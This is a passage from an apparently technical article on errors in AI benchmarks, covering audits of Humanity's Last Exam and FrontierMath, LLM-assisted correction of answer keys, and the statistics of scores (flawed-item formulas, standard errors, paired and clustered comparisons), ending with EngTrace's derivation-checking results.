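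With Gemma, humans had to review 20% of the items in FOLIO and 5% of those in MALLS to get 90% of the formulas correct. If they reviewed the original items in random order, they would need to review 76% of either dataset. The order of review explains only part of this reduction, because the model's replacements had already fixed many formulas before any human saw them. When a model wrote every formula from scratch and humans reviewed the results in random order, they had to review 61% of the FOLIO items and 29% of the MALLS items to reach 90%.

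These savings are simulated, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer corrects every wrong formula they see, while the real reviewers disagreed on up to one item in eleven. The approach also depends on the model rarely rejecting correct formulas. Gemma rejected about 3% of them on FOLIO, but Brunello and colleagues advise checking this on a small sample before using the method on new data. They also applied the method to 213 formulas that instructors had already verified, and the model's replacements introduced errors into up to 5% of them. At the 5% rate, the replacements would introduce more errors than they could fix in a benchmark with only 2% of its references wrong, unless humans approved every change.

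### Corrections that introduce errors

Human corrections can also be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues revised the high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, 100 of which also appeared in MMLU-Redux, an earlier revision by 14 human experts. The two revisions agreed on 99 of these questions. On the other, one of the earlier experts had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but even a 1% rate of new errors would matter in a benchmark that had few to begin with.

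Language models may do more harm when they rewrite whole questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which Balepur and colleagues asked models to repair flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. An automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions. No expert confirmed these flaws, and many may be minor wording problems. Still, a corrected item should be treated as a new one, and a reviewer who did not write the correction should solve it blind before it replaces the original.

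## Auditing and correcting a published benchmark

Correcting an item in a public benchmark also means dealing with every score that used the old version. *Humanity's Last Exam* and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have both had to do this on a large scale. Neither is an engineering benchmark, but *Humanity's Last Exam* includes roughly 100 engineering questions, which were among the hardest to settle.

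### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

Phan and colleagues explain that the reviewers who admitted questions to the exam did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, therefore asked the public to look for errors after release. Scale AI offered a bounty for errors that made a question or its answer invalid, excluding minor typos. The corrections from a bounty don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many questions the participants checked and found sound.

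In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an estimate that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflict with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

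The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts assessed the questions, and the authors could answer objections. The disagreement rate in this review was about 18%.

Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from the rule for counting an error. When the organisers counted every question to which at least one expert objected, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. The added 7% are questions where an expert objected but the objection did not prevail. They account for 7 of the 11 points in the gap, and the other 4 are close to FutureHouse's margin of error.

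The two groups also defined errors differently. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature, but an answer based on a contributor's own experiments can contradict published papers and still be right. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that some outside reviewers instead searched for a source that would support an open-ended answer.

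The organisers' method is biased in the other direction. Authors have a reason to defend their questions, since acceptance brought co-authorship and sometimes a prize, and they often know more about the topic than the reviewers. An answer is probably right if its author defends it by producing an old paper, but if the author prevails because nobody else can check the experiment, the question stays in without independent confirmation. Even by the organisers' lower figure, experts dispute nearly one answer in five in these subjects.

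The organisers' rate of 15.4% for the whole exam came from a separate audit. Students from leading US universities solved a sample of questions in full, then discussed any differences with authors and organisers until they agreed. The organisers used the first round to find common faults, such as answers that depend on rounded numbers, and removed or revised questions with similar faults before auditing a second sample.

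Phan and colleagues give the sample size as 300 questions per round in the preprint but 200 in the journal version. The rate doesn't match a whole number of questions in either case, since 31 of 200 would be 15.5% and 46 of 300 would be 15.3%. The organisers presumably excluded or weighted some questions. With a sample of 200, the margin of sampling error would be about 5 percentage points either way.

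### Separate verdicts on problem, answer and solution

None of these estimates identifies the faulty questions outside the samples. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which of all 2,500 questions were faulty. They work at Alibaba, several of them on the team that develops its Qwen models.

Each question received separate verdicts of valid, invalid or uncertain on its problem, reference answer and reference solution. A faulty solution beside a correct answer doesn't affect a model's score, because scoring doesn't use the solution. But a model can lose a point on an ambiguous problem even when the reference answer is defensible.

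In the first stage, outside experts judged the three parts. Language models then made eight attempts at each question, and the researchers compared the results with the reference answer. Alibaba's own experts weighed both kinds of evidence and kept unchanged only the 668 questions in which they found no fault with the problem or answer.

In the second stage, two outside teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable. Each team corrected the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. Models could also propose repairs. The in-house experts then chose a version or combined several, making as few edits as possible and preserving what the question was meant to test. They certified 1,143 revised questions and marked the other 689 as uncertain.

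The 1,143 figure includes questions where only the reference solution changed, so it is not a count of wrong answers. The published scores allow a rough estimate of the share of questions with a revised problem or answer. For five of the seven models, the gain on all text-only questions was 26% of the gain on questions with a revised problem or answer. Questions where neither changed should contribute nothing to the gain, so about 26% of the text-only questions must have had a revised problem or answer. Some of those revisions only repaired notation, but the estimate also leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions.

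### What was wrong with the questions

Zhai and colleagues sort the defects into 19 types: five in problems, ten in solutions and four in answers. Most answer defects are incorrect answers rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones. Incorrect answers account for 71% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

The most common type of problem defect varies by subject. In computer science, 95% of problem defects are errors in notation or terminology that change the meaning. In physics, 57% are ambiguous or contradictory statements, and in biology and medicine, 33% are false factual premises.

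The account of solution defects is less reliable because it defines one type in two ways. The list of types defines the third type of solution error as a step that contradicts established facts, but the results describe it as missing information. This is the most common solution defect in mathematics, at 40%, so readers can't tell whether the main problem there was incorrect steps or missing information.

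One repaired physics question concerns excitons. An exciton is an electron in a semiconductor bound to the "hole" it left behind, and its binding energy is the energy needed to separate the two. The original solution confused this energy with the band gap and with the position of a peak in the spectrum. It arrived at a negative value for the Rydberg energy Ry*, which sets the scale of the binding and has to be positive. The repaired values are 0.5 electronvolts for Ry*, 2 for the binding energy of the first level and 0.08 for the third. They fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material,

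binding energy of level n = Ry* / (n − ½)²

since 0.5/0.25 is 2 and 0.5/6.25 is 0.08. Anyone who knows the formula can confirm this repair without trusting the people or the models who proposed it.

### Why the engineering questions stayed uncertain

Engineering questions did not reach the repair stage, which Zhai and colleagues limited to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. They believed that in these fields experts could determine the correct answer and others could reproduce it. They sent questions from fields with "weak verification boundaries or subjective conventions" to the uncertain set.

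Reviewers often could not decide whether the engineering questions that failed the first stage were sound. They accepted only about a quarter of the problem statements and fewer than 30% of the answers, and marked most of the others uncertain. They called almost none of the engineering solutions wrong, but this does not show that the solutions were good, because they marked roughly three quarters of them uncertain. In mathematics, they accepted more than 92% of the problem statements and called 66% of the solutions wrong.

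Part of the difficulty is that engineering problems often leave conventions and assumptions unstated, and a reviewer who has to guess them can't judge whether an answer is right. The physics results support this explanation. Physics was included in the repair stage, but reviewers accepted only 30% of the problem statements for physics questions that had failed the first stage, a rate much closer to that of engineering than to that of mathematics.

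The choice of reviewers is probably another part of the explanation. Zhai and colleagues say that their experts had trained in the five subjects covered by the repair stage, which did not include engineering. A mathematician may mark a question about soil settlement as uncertain because they don't know the subject. The *EngTrace* review suggests that engineers can check engineering questions, although their job was easier because the templates were based on textbooks and writers were available to revise them.

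Each uncertain question is labeled with the expertise it needs, so that engineers could review it. Until they do, a score on the certified questions gives little information about engineering reasoning.

### FrontierMath's second version

Mathematics should be the easiest subject to audit, since a correct answer does not depend on measurements or professional conventions. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presents a benchmark of original problems from more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answer is an integer or another mathematical object that a program can compare with the reference answer.

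Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks, and planned more reviews and larger bounties for finding errors.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before it updated any scores. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. Epoch AI described the errors as "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

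Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were flawed and the second reviewers caught every flaw, they would find at most one flawed problem in a sample of only 20 about three times in 10,000. The problems added after the first estimate may have been worse, although Tier 4, the newest and hardest part, had errors in 19 of 50 problems (38%), a slightly lower rate than the 128 of 300 (43%) in the first three tiers. The second reviewers may have counted only some kinds of error or missed most of the flaws. If they sampled from similar problems and used the same definition of an error, they caught about one flaw in eight.

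Stronger models also made the errors easier to find. In 2024 no model solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's failure on a problem was almost no evidence that the problem was flawed. By June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected problems in the first three tiers. If 42% of the problems are flawed, and a model solves 87% of the sound ones and never matches a flawed reference, the formula from the previous section implies that about 85% of the problems it fails are flawed. In 2024 the share would have been 42%, the same as for a problem picked at random.

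### Repair, removal and uncertainty

The two audits dealt with faulty items differently.

| Outcome | *HLE-Verified* | FrontierMath, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 (27%) | 203 (58%) |
| Revised | 1,143 (46%) | 135 (39%) |
| Removed | 0 | 12 (3%) |
| Marked uncertain | 689 (28%) | 0 |

Repairing flawed items keeps the number of items and the mix of topics, but it can introduce new errors or change what an item tests. For example, if a beam problem omits the support conditions, an auditor can make it solvable by stating that both ends are fixed, but the problem then no longer tests whether a model detects the omission, which may have been its purpose.

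Removing faulty items avoids these risks but can make a benchmark easier, because the items that nobody can repair are often the hardest. Epoch removed 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the first three tiers (4%) but 7 of the 19 in Tier 4 (37%). Few people can establish the correct answer to a Tier 4 problem, which would explain the difference.

Marking an item as uncertain keeps it available for a reviewer who knows the subject better. In the meantime, whoever runs the test has to decide whether to include it. Zhai and colleagues argue for leaving it out, because a flawed item biases scores, whereas omitting a valid one mainly reduces coverage. That holds if the omitted items are spread evenly across subjects. If they are concentrated in engineering, engineering counts for less in the average, which then favours models that are better at mathematics than at engineering.

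For most engineering sets, repairing a flawed item seems the best default if an engineer can supply the missing condition and the revised item passes a blind check. Items that cannot be repaired this way should not count toward the main score, and the benchmark should report how many were removed from each subject.

### What a version number has to cover

Epoch AI's records from January 2026 show why a log should state which part of an item changed. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults in two problems that had affected scores. One fault was in the scoring program, so Epoch could rescore the answers models had already given, and it found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

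In the other case the problem statement was wrong. The stored answers were useless because they answered a different question, so Epoch retested models on the corrected problem. Only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. To save effort, Epoch retested only models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. A model that had solved 4 of the 48 private problems would have scored 8.3% and been excluded, with no chance to gain another 2.1 points. Epoch disclosed the cut-off in the log.

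A third fault was in a public sample problem, whose statement did not match what its author had intended. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written. Epoch corrected the statement but left the old scores unchanged, since the public problems only serve as illustrations. On a scored set, whether those models stayed marked wrong would depend on whether the statement or the answer was changed.

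Some new versions in the same log change none of the problems. Version 1.1.0 raised the limit on how much text a model could process and produce by a factor of ten, after more and more models had exceeded it. Later versions updated the testing software and allowed 2% of the problems in a run to fail for technical reasons. All of these changes can affect accuracy, so a version number should identify the whole procedure as well as the problems.

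A useful log gives each item a permanent identifier and records the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the evidence for the new answer. It should also record which results the maintainers rescored, which they obtained from new runs and which they left alone. Zhai and colleagues come close to this for the items, marking which of the three parts of each question they changed and adding a short note. Epoch AI publishes only totals for version 2 because it keeps most of the problems private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 135 corrections.

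*Humanity's Last Exam* describes a planned version, HLE-Rolling, that will be updated regularly with corrections and new questions. It should have fewer errors than a fixed exam, but scores from different months will come from different sets of questions. Comparing two models fairly will require running both on the same dated version.

### Do corrections drift towards the models' answers?

If auditors use language models to check a benchmark and replace a reference answer with the one the models give, the models' scores rise whether or not the new answer is right.

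Models influenced *HLE-Verified* at several points. A question could go back to the experts if models' answers strongly disagreed with the answer key, so an error in the key was less likely to be noticed when models made the same error. In the repair stage, the repairing model's prompt included earlier models' responses along with the question. Another model could then choose among the proposed repairs.

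Zhai and colleagues treat all this as supporting evidence and leave the final decision to experts. They do not accept agreement between models as proof that an answer is correct. They instruct the repairing model to return nothing if it is unsure, and the model comparing repairs to choose none rather than an unreliable one. The two outside teams also work independently of each other.

One of their own examples suggests that a correction can still go wrong. It concerns speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models. A fast draft model proposes the next piece of text, and a slower target model accepts it with probability

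min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models assign to that piece. The question described a sanity check in which the same model plays both roles, and asked for the expected acceptance rate. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors do the calculation slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1, since identical probabilities have a ratio of 1.

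The revised answer is right in theory, but the original is right on real hardware, because any difference between the two sets of probabilities lowers the average acceptance rate. Suppose there are two possible words, and rounding gives them draft probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 but target probabilities of 0.500 and 0.500. The average acceptance rate is the sum of the smaller probability for each word, 0.500 + 0.499 = 0.999. An engineer running the check would need to know that 0.999 is not a bug. Zhai and colleagues regard the original answer as a confusion of theory with implementation, but a sanity check tests an implementation. The revision arguably replaced a practical question with a textbook one, despite the rule that repairs must preserve what a question tests.

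The exact value of 1 follows directly from the standard formula, so it is the kind of answer that a model would readily give and a reviewer readily accept. However, nothing indicates that models caused this change.

Accuracy rose after the revision, which Zhai and colleagues cite as evidence that the repairs worked, but it would also have risen if the answers had drifted towards the models' mistakes. The same drift could explain their finding that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The models' average confidence on questions with faulty problem statements is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the answer key. It rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair, so the new statements were probably clearer, though this doesn't show that the new answers are correct.

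There is also little sign that the team favoured its own company's model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained about as much from the revisions as its competitors did. This comparison would not detect a drift towards answers that all strong models share.

A direct test would measure how often the procedure replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Brunello and colleagues did this with their instructor-verified logic formulas. Zhai and colleagues could send their 668 unchanged questions through the repair stage and count how many answers change. That count would probably understate the error rate, because questions on which experts and models already agreed were more likely to be among the 668. A harder test would use questions that have proven answers but that most models get wrong, and FrontierMath's private problems should include some.

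## How flawed items and small samples distort a score

A published accuracy can differ from a model's real ability for two reasons. Flawed items usually lower the figure, because a model matches a wrong reference answer less often than a correct one. The limited number of items also makes the figure uncertain, so it may be too high or too low. Adding items reduces this uncertainty, but it reduces the effect of flawed items only if a smaller share of the new items is flawed.

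### How much flawed items lower a score

As before, ρ is the share of items that are flawed, a is a model's accuracy on sound items, and m is its chance of matching the reference answer of a flawed item. Sound items contribute (1 − ρ)a to the score and flawed items contribute ρm, so

observed accuracy = (1 − ρ)a + ρm

Suppose a fifth of the items are flawed (ρ = 0.2), and a model solves 90% of the sound items and matches the reference answer on 5% of the flawed ones. Its observed accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

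If 19% of a benchmark's items have flawed reference answers, a model that solves every sound item but matches none of the flawed answers would score 81%. The benchmark would appear to leave 19 points of room for progress, even though the model had missed only flawed items. The model could score higher only by matching flawed answers, perhaps because it shared the authors' misconceptions or had seen the answer key in training.

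Flawed items also shrink the gap between models. If two models match flawed references at the same rate m, the observed gap is (1 − ρ) times the gap on sound items, so with ρ = 0.2 a lead of 10 points becomes 8. If their rates differ, the weaker model can score higher. Suppose the weaker model solves 88% of the sound items but matches 15% of the flawed references. It scores 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 73.4%, slightly more than the better model's 73%.

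It is tempting to rearrange the formula and recover a from a published score:

a = (observed accuracy − ρm) / (1 − ρ)

An audit can estimate ρ, the share of items with flawed reference answers, but it is harder to find m, the rate at which the model matches those flawed answers. If observed accuracy is 73% and ρ = 0.2, the model's accuracy on the remaining items, a, is 91% if it never matches a flawed reference and 79% if it matches half of them.

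### The formula applied to Humanity's Last Exam

The corrected version of *Humanity's Last Exam* can be used to check this reasoning. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models, averaging over five answers to each question. Their results table gives seven of the models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the revision. As explained earlier, dividing a model's gain on the whole exam by its gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed, which should be the same for every model.

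GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions with a revised problem or answer, and from 33.4% to 43.3% overall. The overall gain of 9.95 points is 0.26 times the gain of 38.04 points on revised questions, and the ratio is almost the same for two other models.

| Model | Revised questions, before and after | All questions, before and after | Implied share revised | Implied accuracy on unchanged questions |
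|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0%, 48.9% | 40.4%, 48.2% | 26.0% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4%, 52.5% | 33.4%, 43.3% | 26.2% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3%, 43.1% | 19.9%, 29.0% | 26.0% | 24% |

The share is also 26% for two Claude models, but it is 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These shares are based on the results table. The paper's text gives slightly different overall gains, which would change the last two shares to 27% and 26%, so a copying error may explain why they stand out.

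The seven models' scores on the revised questions before they were revised are a rough measure of m. They range from 8% to 20%, well above the 5% in the earlier example. Some revisions only fixed notation in questions whose answers were already right, which would raise these scores.

The last column of the table comes from subtracting the revised questions' contribution from the total. The revised questions became easier than the unchanged ones. GPT-5.2 solved 52% of the revised questions but only 40% of the unchanged ones, and Grok 4.1 solved 43% and 24%, respectively.

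This could be because the filter kept only questions that earlier models failed. An easy question could pass the filter if its reference answer was wrong, and it would still be easy once the answer was corrected.

Two other explanations are possible. The unchanged questions include those that the reviewers marked uncertain, and any undetected errors in them would lower the scores. Some corrections may also have moved the answers closer to what models tend to say, which would raise the scores on revised questions. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

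The revised questions were easier, so the correction didn't widen the gaps between models the way the simple formula predicts. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Grok 4.1 fell from 20.5 to 19.2 points because Grok gained more on the revised questions.

Calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate, also fell. If a model reports 90% confidence in a group of answers and only 30% are correct, the gap is 60 points. On the revised questions, the error fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2, from 74 to 45 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 83 to 47 for Grok 4.1. On the whole exam, it fell from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2, from 56 to 49 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 73 to 63 for Grok 4.1.

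The fall in calibration error adds little evidence beyond the rise in accuracy. For all seven models, the two changes on the revised questions differ by no more than about three points, as would be expected if the models stayed about as confident as before while more of their answers were marked correct.

### How uncertain a score is

Even a benchmark without errors contains only some of the questions its builders could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error then estimates how much a score would typically vary from one draw to another. For items scored 0 or 1, it is

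standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. About 95% of the time, the accuracy on the whole pool lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score.

In Kevian and colleagues' study of control engineering, Claude 3 Opus solved 86 of 147 problems, or 58.5%. The standard error is √(0.585 × 0.415 / 147), or 4.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 66%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so halving the interval takes four times as many. An interval of plus or minus one point would take about 9,300 problems.

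The pool is idealised, since the 147 textbook and course problems are not a random sample of all control engineering problems. The interval therefore applies at best to similar course problems.

Benchmarks that award partial credit need a more general formula for the standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the formula for items scored 0 or 1 even where scores were fractions, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide. The same mistake would be easy to make with *MechBench*, which scores many items from 0 to 100.

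The usual method of calculating a confidence interval is also less reliable for very low and very high scores. On the old version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, with 48 private problems, Epoch AI reported 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, with a standard error of 6 points, and 2%, or one problem, for Grok 4, with a standard error of 2 points. The usual method would give Grok 4 an interval that extends below zero. The Wilson method, which suits extreme proportions better, gives roughly 0.4% to 11%.

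Neither interval accounts for technical failures. Requests for 8 of Grok's 48 problems ended in errors, and Epoch AI sent those problems straight to scoring, where they generally counted as wrong. If Grok could have solved half of them, its score would have been about 8 points higher.

Part of the uncertainty in a score arises because the model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and averaging several attempts reduces this part. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with a single attempt, averaging two attempts cuts the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

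### Comparing two models on the same items

GPT-4 solved 67 of the same 147 control problems, or 45.6%, which puts Claude 3 Opus 12.9 points ahead. If the models had answered separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be

√(4.06² + 4.11²) = 5.8 points

and the 95% interval for Claude's lead would run from about 2 to 24 points.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same problems. A problem that both solve, or both fail, says nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of problems that only Claude solved and c the number that only GPT-4 solved. Then

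difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The two totals fix b − c at 19. If b is 31 and c is 12, the standard error falls to 4.3 points and the interval narrows to between about 4 and 21 points with the same set of problems.

Pairing helps most when the same problems are hard for both models. If the models have equal standard errors and their item scores correlate at r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Wang, who found that a paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

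Even with pairing, some leads are too small to rule out chance. In the multiple-choice version of the control test, GPT-4 led Claude by 64 to 59 out of 100. The interval for this lead runs from −8 to +18 points without pairing, and pairing would make it exclude zero only if the models disagreed on no more than about six questions. The apparent change of ranking between the two formats could therefore be due to chance.

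Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% error rate would produce about three false differences. Gull and colleagues therefore used Holm's method, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies the strictest threshold, here 0.05/55, to the strongest. After this correction, 36 of the 55 pairs in *EngTrace* differed significantly. Among the five best models, which scored between 96.9% and 98.8%, only three of the ten pairs did.

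The correction works only if it covers every comparison the researchers made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to every pair of models, so users can't correct only for the results they choose to report.

### Why 15 variants are not 15 independent items

*EngTrace*'s 2,250 items come from 150 templates with 15 variants each. A model that doesn't know how to find the mean lifetime of pumps in parallel will probably fail several variants of the same template, and a model that does will probably pass most. Further variants still show how often the model slips, but they add less information than new problems would.

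A common approximation converts n related items into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of variants per template and r is the correlation between the scores on two variants of the same template. All 2,250 items count in full when r is 0, but only 150 count when r is 1, because further variants of a template then add no information.

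The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 80.8%. If all 2,250 items were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.6 points on either side, but Gull and colleagues report an interval from 76.4% to 84.9%, or about 4.2 points on either side. That width corresponds to roughly 330 independent items and a correlation of about 0.4.

The 95% confidence interval comes from a bootstrap over templates. A program draws 150 templates at random, allowing repeats, and includes all 15 variants of each. It calculates the accuracy and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual items instead would have treated the variants as independent and made the interval too narrow.

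The effect can be just as large in other kinds of benchmark. Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, but allowing for shared passages roughly tripled it to 1.34. On another reading test, the increase was only 10%, so measuring the correlation between questions is better than assuming a standard correction.

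Some *EngTrace* templates switch between solution paths, while others only change the numbers and so probably produce more similar items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that a common statistical model, which assumes the same correlation within every group, is only an approximation when groups differ in this way. Miller's formula doesn't need that assumption because it takes the correlations directly from the scores.

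Many evaluations omit these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a reported 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about two thirds of the time.

### When the ranking survives

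Despite these errors, accuracy is easy to compute and reproducible when a program matches the answers, and repeated runs tend to give similar totals. When Gull and colleagues ran their four lowest-scoring models three more times, the standard deviation of each model's accuracy was at most 0.8 points.

Many users also need only a rough ranking, and flaws that affect all models alike leave the ranking intact. *Humanity's Last Exam* is good evidence that this can happen. A revision changed about a quarter of the scored questions, and the seven models in the results table each gained 8 to 12 points, but none overtook another. The only change in the ranking was that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, tied at 30.0% before the revision, ended 0.6 points apart.

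The corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43 problems, of which 41 are private and count towards the score. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is nearly 8 percentage points. A large lead that remains after the correction is meaningful, but chance could reverse the order of two models a few points apart.

Close scores are unreliable on larger benchmarks too. The revision of *Humanity's Last Exam* raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 11.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 7.8, a difference of 3.7 points that could have erased a smaller lead. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.5 points before the revision and 1.4 points after it, which is about one standard error for an unpaired comparison on 2,500 questions. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

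Such differences can have practical consequences. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that developers often use benchmark scores to decide on funding and research. It warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weak models and penalise better ones.

A stable ranking also does not show that the scores themselves are accurate. An engineering firm that wants to know how many calculations a model will get wrong needs an accurate score, but the model in the first example would score 73% even though it solves 90% of sound problems. Adding more items of the same quality would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error. With 10,000 independent items, the 95% interval would run from about 72% to 74%, still far below 90%.

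A flaw that affects some models more than others can also distort their ranking. The scoring fault that Epoch AI corrected in January 2026 had lowered the scores of GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2, all OpenAI models, by 2.1 points each. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, but this fault put its models at a disadvantage.

A flaw can also favour one company's models. GPT-5, for instance, may share mistakes with GPT-5 Mini, which wrote ERI's answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, and GPT-5 matched 60% of those wrong answers while a competitor matched 20%, GPT-5 would gain an undeserved lead of 1.6 points. Repeating the runs would not remove the lead, and with enough items it would be statistically significant.

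## Right answers, wrong derivations

Accuracy measures only final answers, so it would not assess derivations even with a perfect answer key and unlimited items. A model can reach the correct result through a faulty step, or reason soundly almost to the end and then get the answer wrong because of a small mistake.

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested models on 420 problems about hypersonic flow and heating, which engineers must understand to design heat shields. One problem asks for a proof that at very high speeds a body's pressure, lift and drag coefficients stop depending on its Mach number, which is its speed divided by the speed of sound. GPT-5.2 reached this correct conclusion, but its derivation was faulty because it used a small-disturbance theory that holds only up to about Mach 3.

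That theory cannot support the conclusion, because it gives the pressure coefficient on a surface at a small angle θ as 2θ/√(M² − 1), which halves between Mach 5 and Mach 10. GLM-5 used hypersonic theory, in which the coefficient approaches 2 sin²θ, which does not depend on M. A scorer that checked only the conclusion would pass both models, as well as a model that copied the conclusion from the question.

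The opposite case comes from the control problems of Kevian and colleagues. In one problem, a system's input and output are related by H(s) = 2/(s + 1) + α/(s + 2), and the model must find the values of α for which the output first moves the wrong way after a sudden input. This happens when H is zero at some positive s. With hints, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both derived the right condition, −(4 + α)/(2 + α) > 0, but neither could solve it to get −4 < α < −2. If only the final answer were graded, both would score 0, the same as a model that made no progress.

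### Milestones and the arithmetic check

Gull and colleagues designed *EngTrace* to measure both kinds of mismatch. Final-answer accuracy works as described earlier. The other measures use the model's derivation.

A milestone is a value that the reference solution states and the question does not give. A program searches the response for each milestone, allowing an error of 0.5% and a change of units. An LLM judge then rules on the milestones that the program could not find, which make up 11% to 24% of the total, depending on the model. The judge can call a milestone reached, missing or not needed for the model's route, but only reached milestones earn credit:

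milestone coverage = milestones reached / milestones in the reference solution

The viscosity problem described earlier has seven milestones. Qwen3-235B-2507 got the answer wrong but was credited with three of them, a coverage of 0.43. The program accepted the model's value of 62.8058 for M × T as the reference value of 62,805.8 in other units. The judge credited σ² and the denominator, which the model had computed in square metres. But converting the units was the model's mistake, so all three credited values contain the error that made the answer wrong.

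Two of the other milestones are steps towards the correction factor Ω, which is given in the question. A solver who uses the given value would normally reach five of the seven milestones and score 0.71, even with a perfect solution.

The arithmetic check uses the numbers the model printed, not the reference solution, to recompute each displayed calculation it can parse. It flags any result that is not a correct rounding of the recomputed value. In Qwen's response, it could parse three calculations and flagged the division with the wrong power of ten.

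It also flags much smaller errors, such as 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, where the correct value is 0.95263. If the final answer were proportional to this number, it would be off by 0.04% and would still be marked correct under the 0.2% tolerance.

### Results for eleven models

The table gives the main results of Gull and colleagues. The last two columns show the share of correct answers with at least one arithmetic flag and the average number of calculations the program could check per response.

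| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Templates solved on all 15 variants | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with a flag | Calculations checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90% | 89.9% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 87% | 92.2% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 83% | 91.2% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 85% | 91.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
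| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 81% | 89.7% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 81% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
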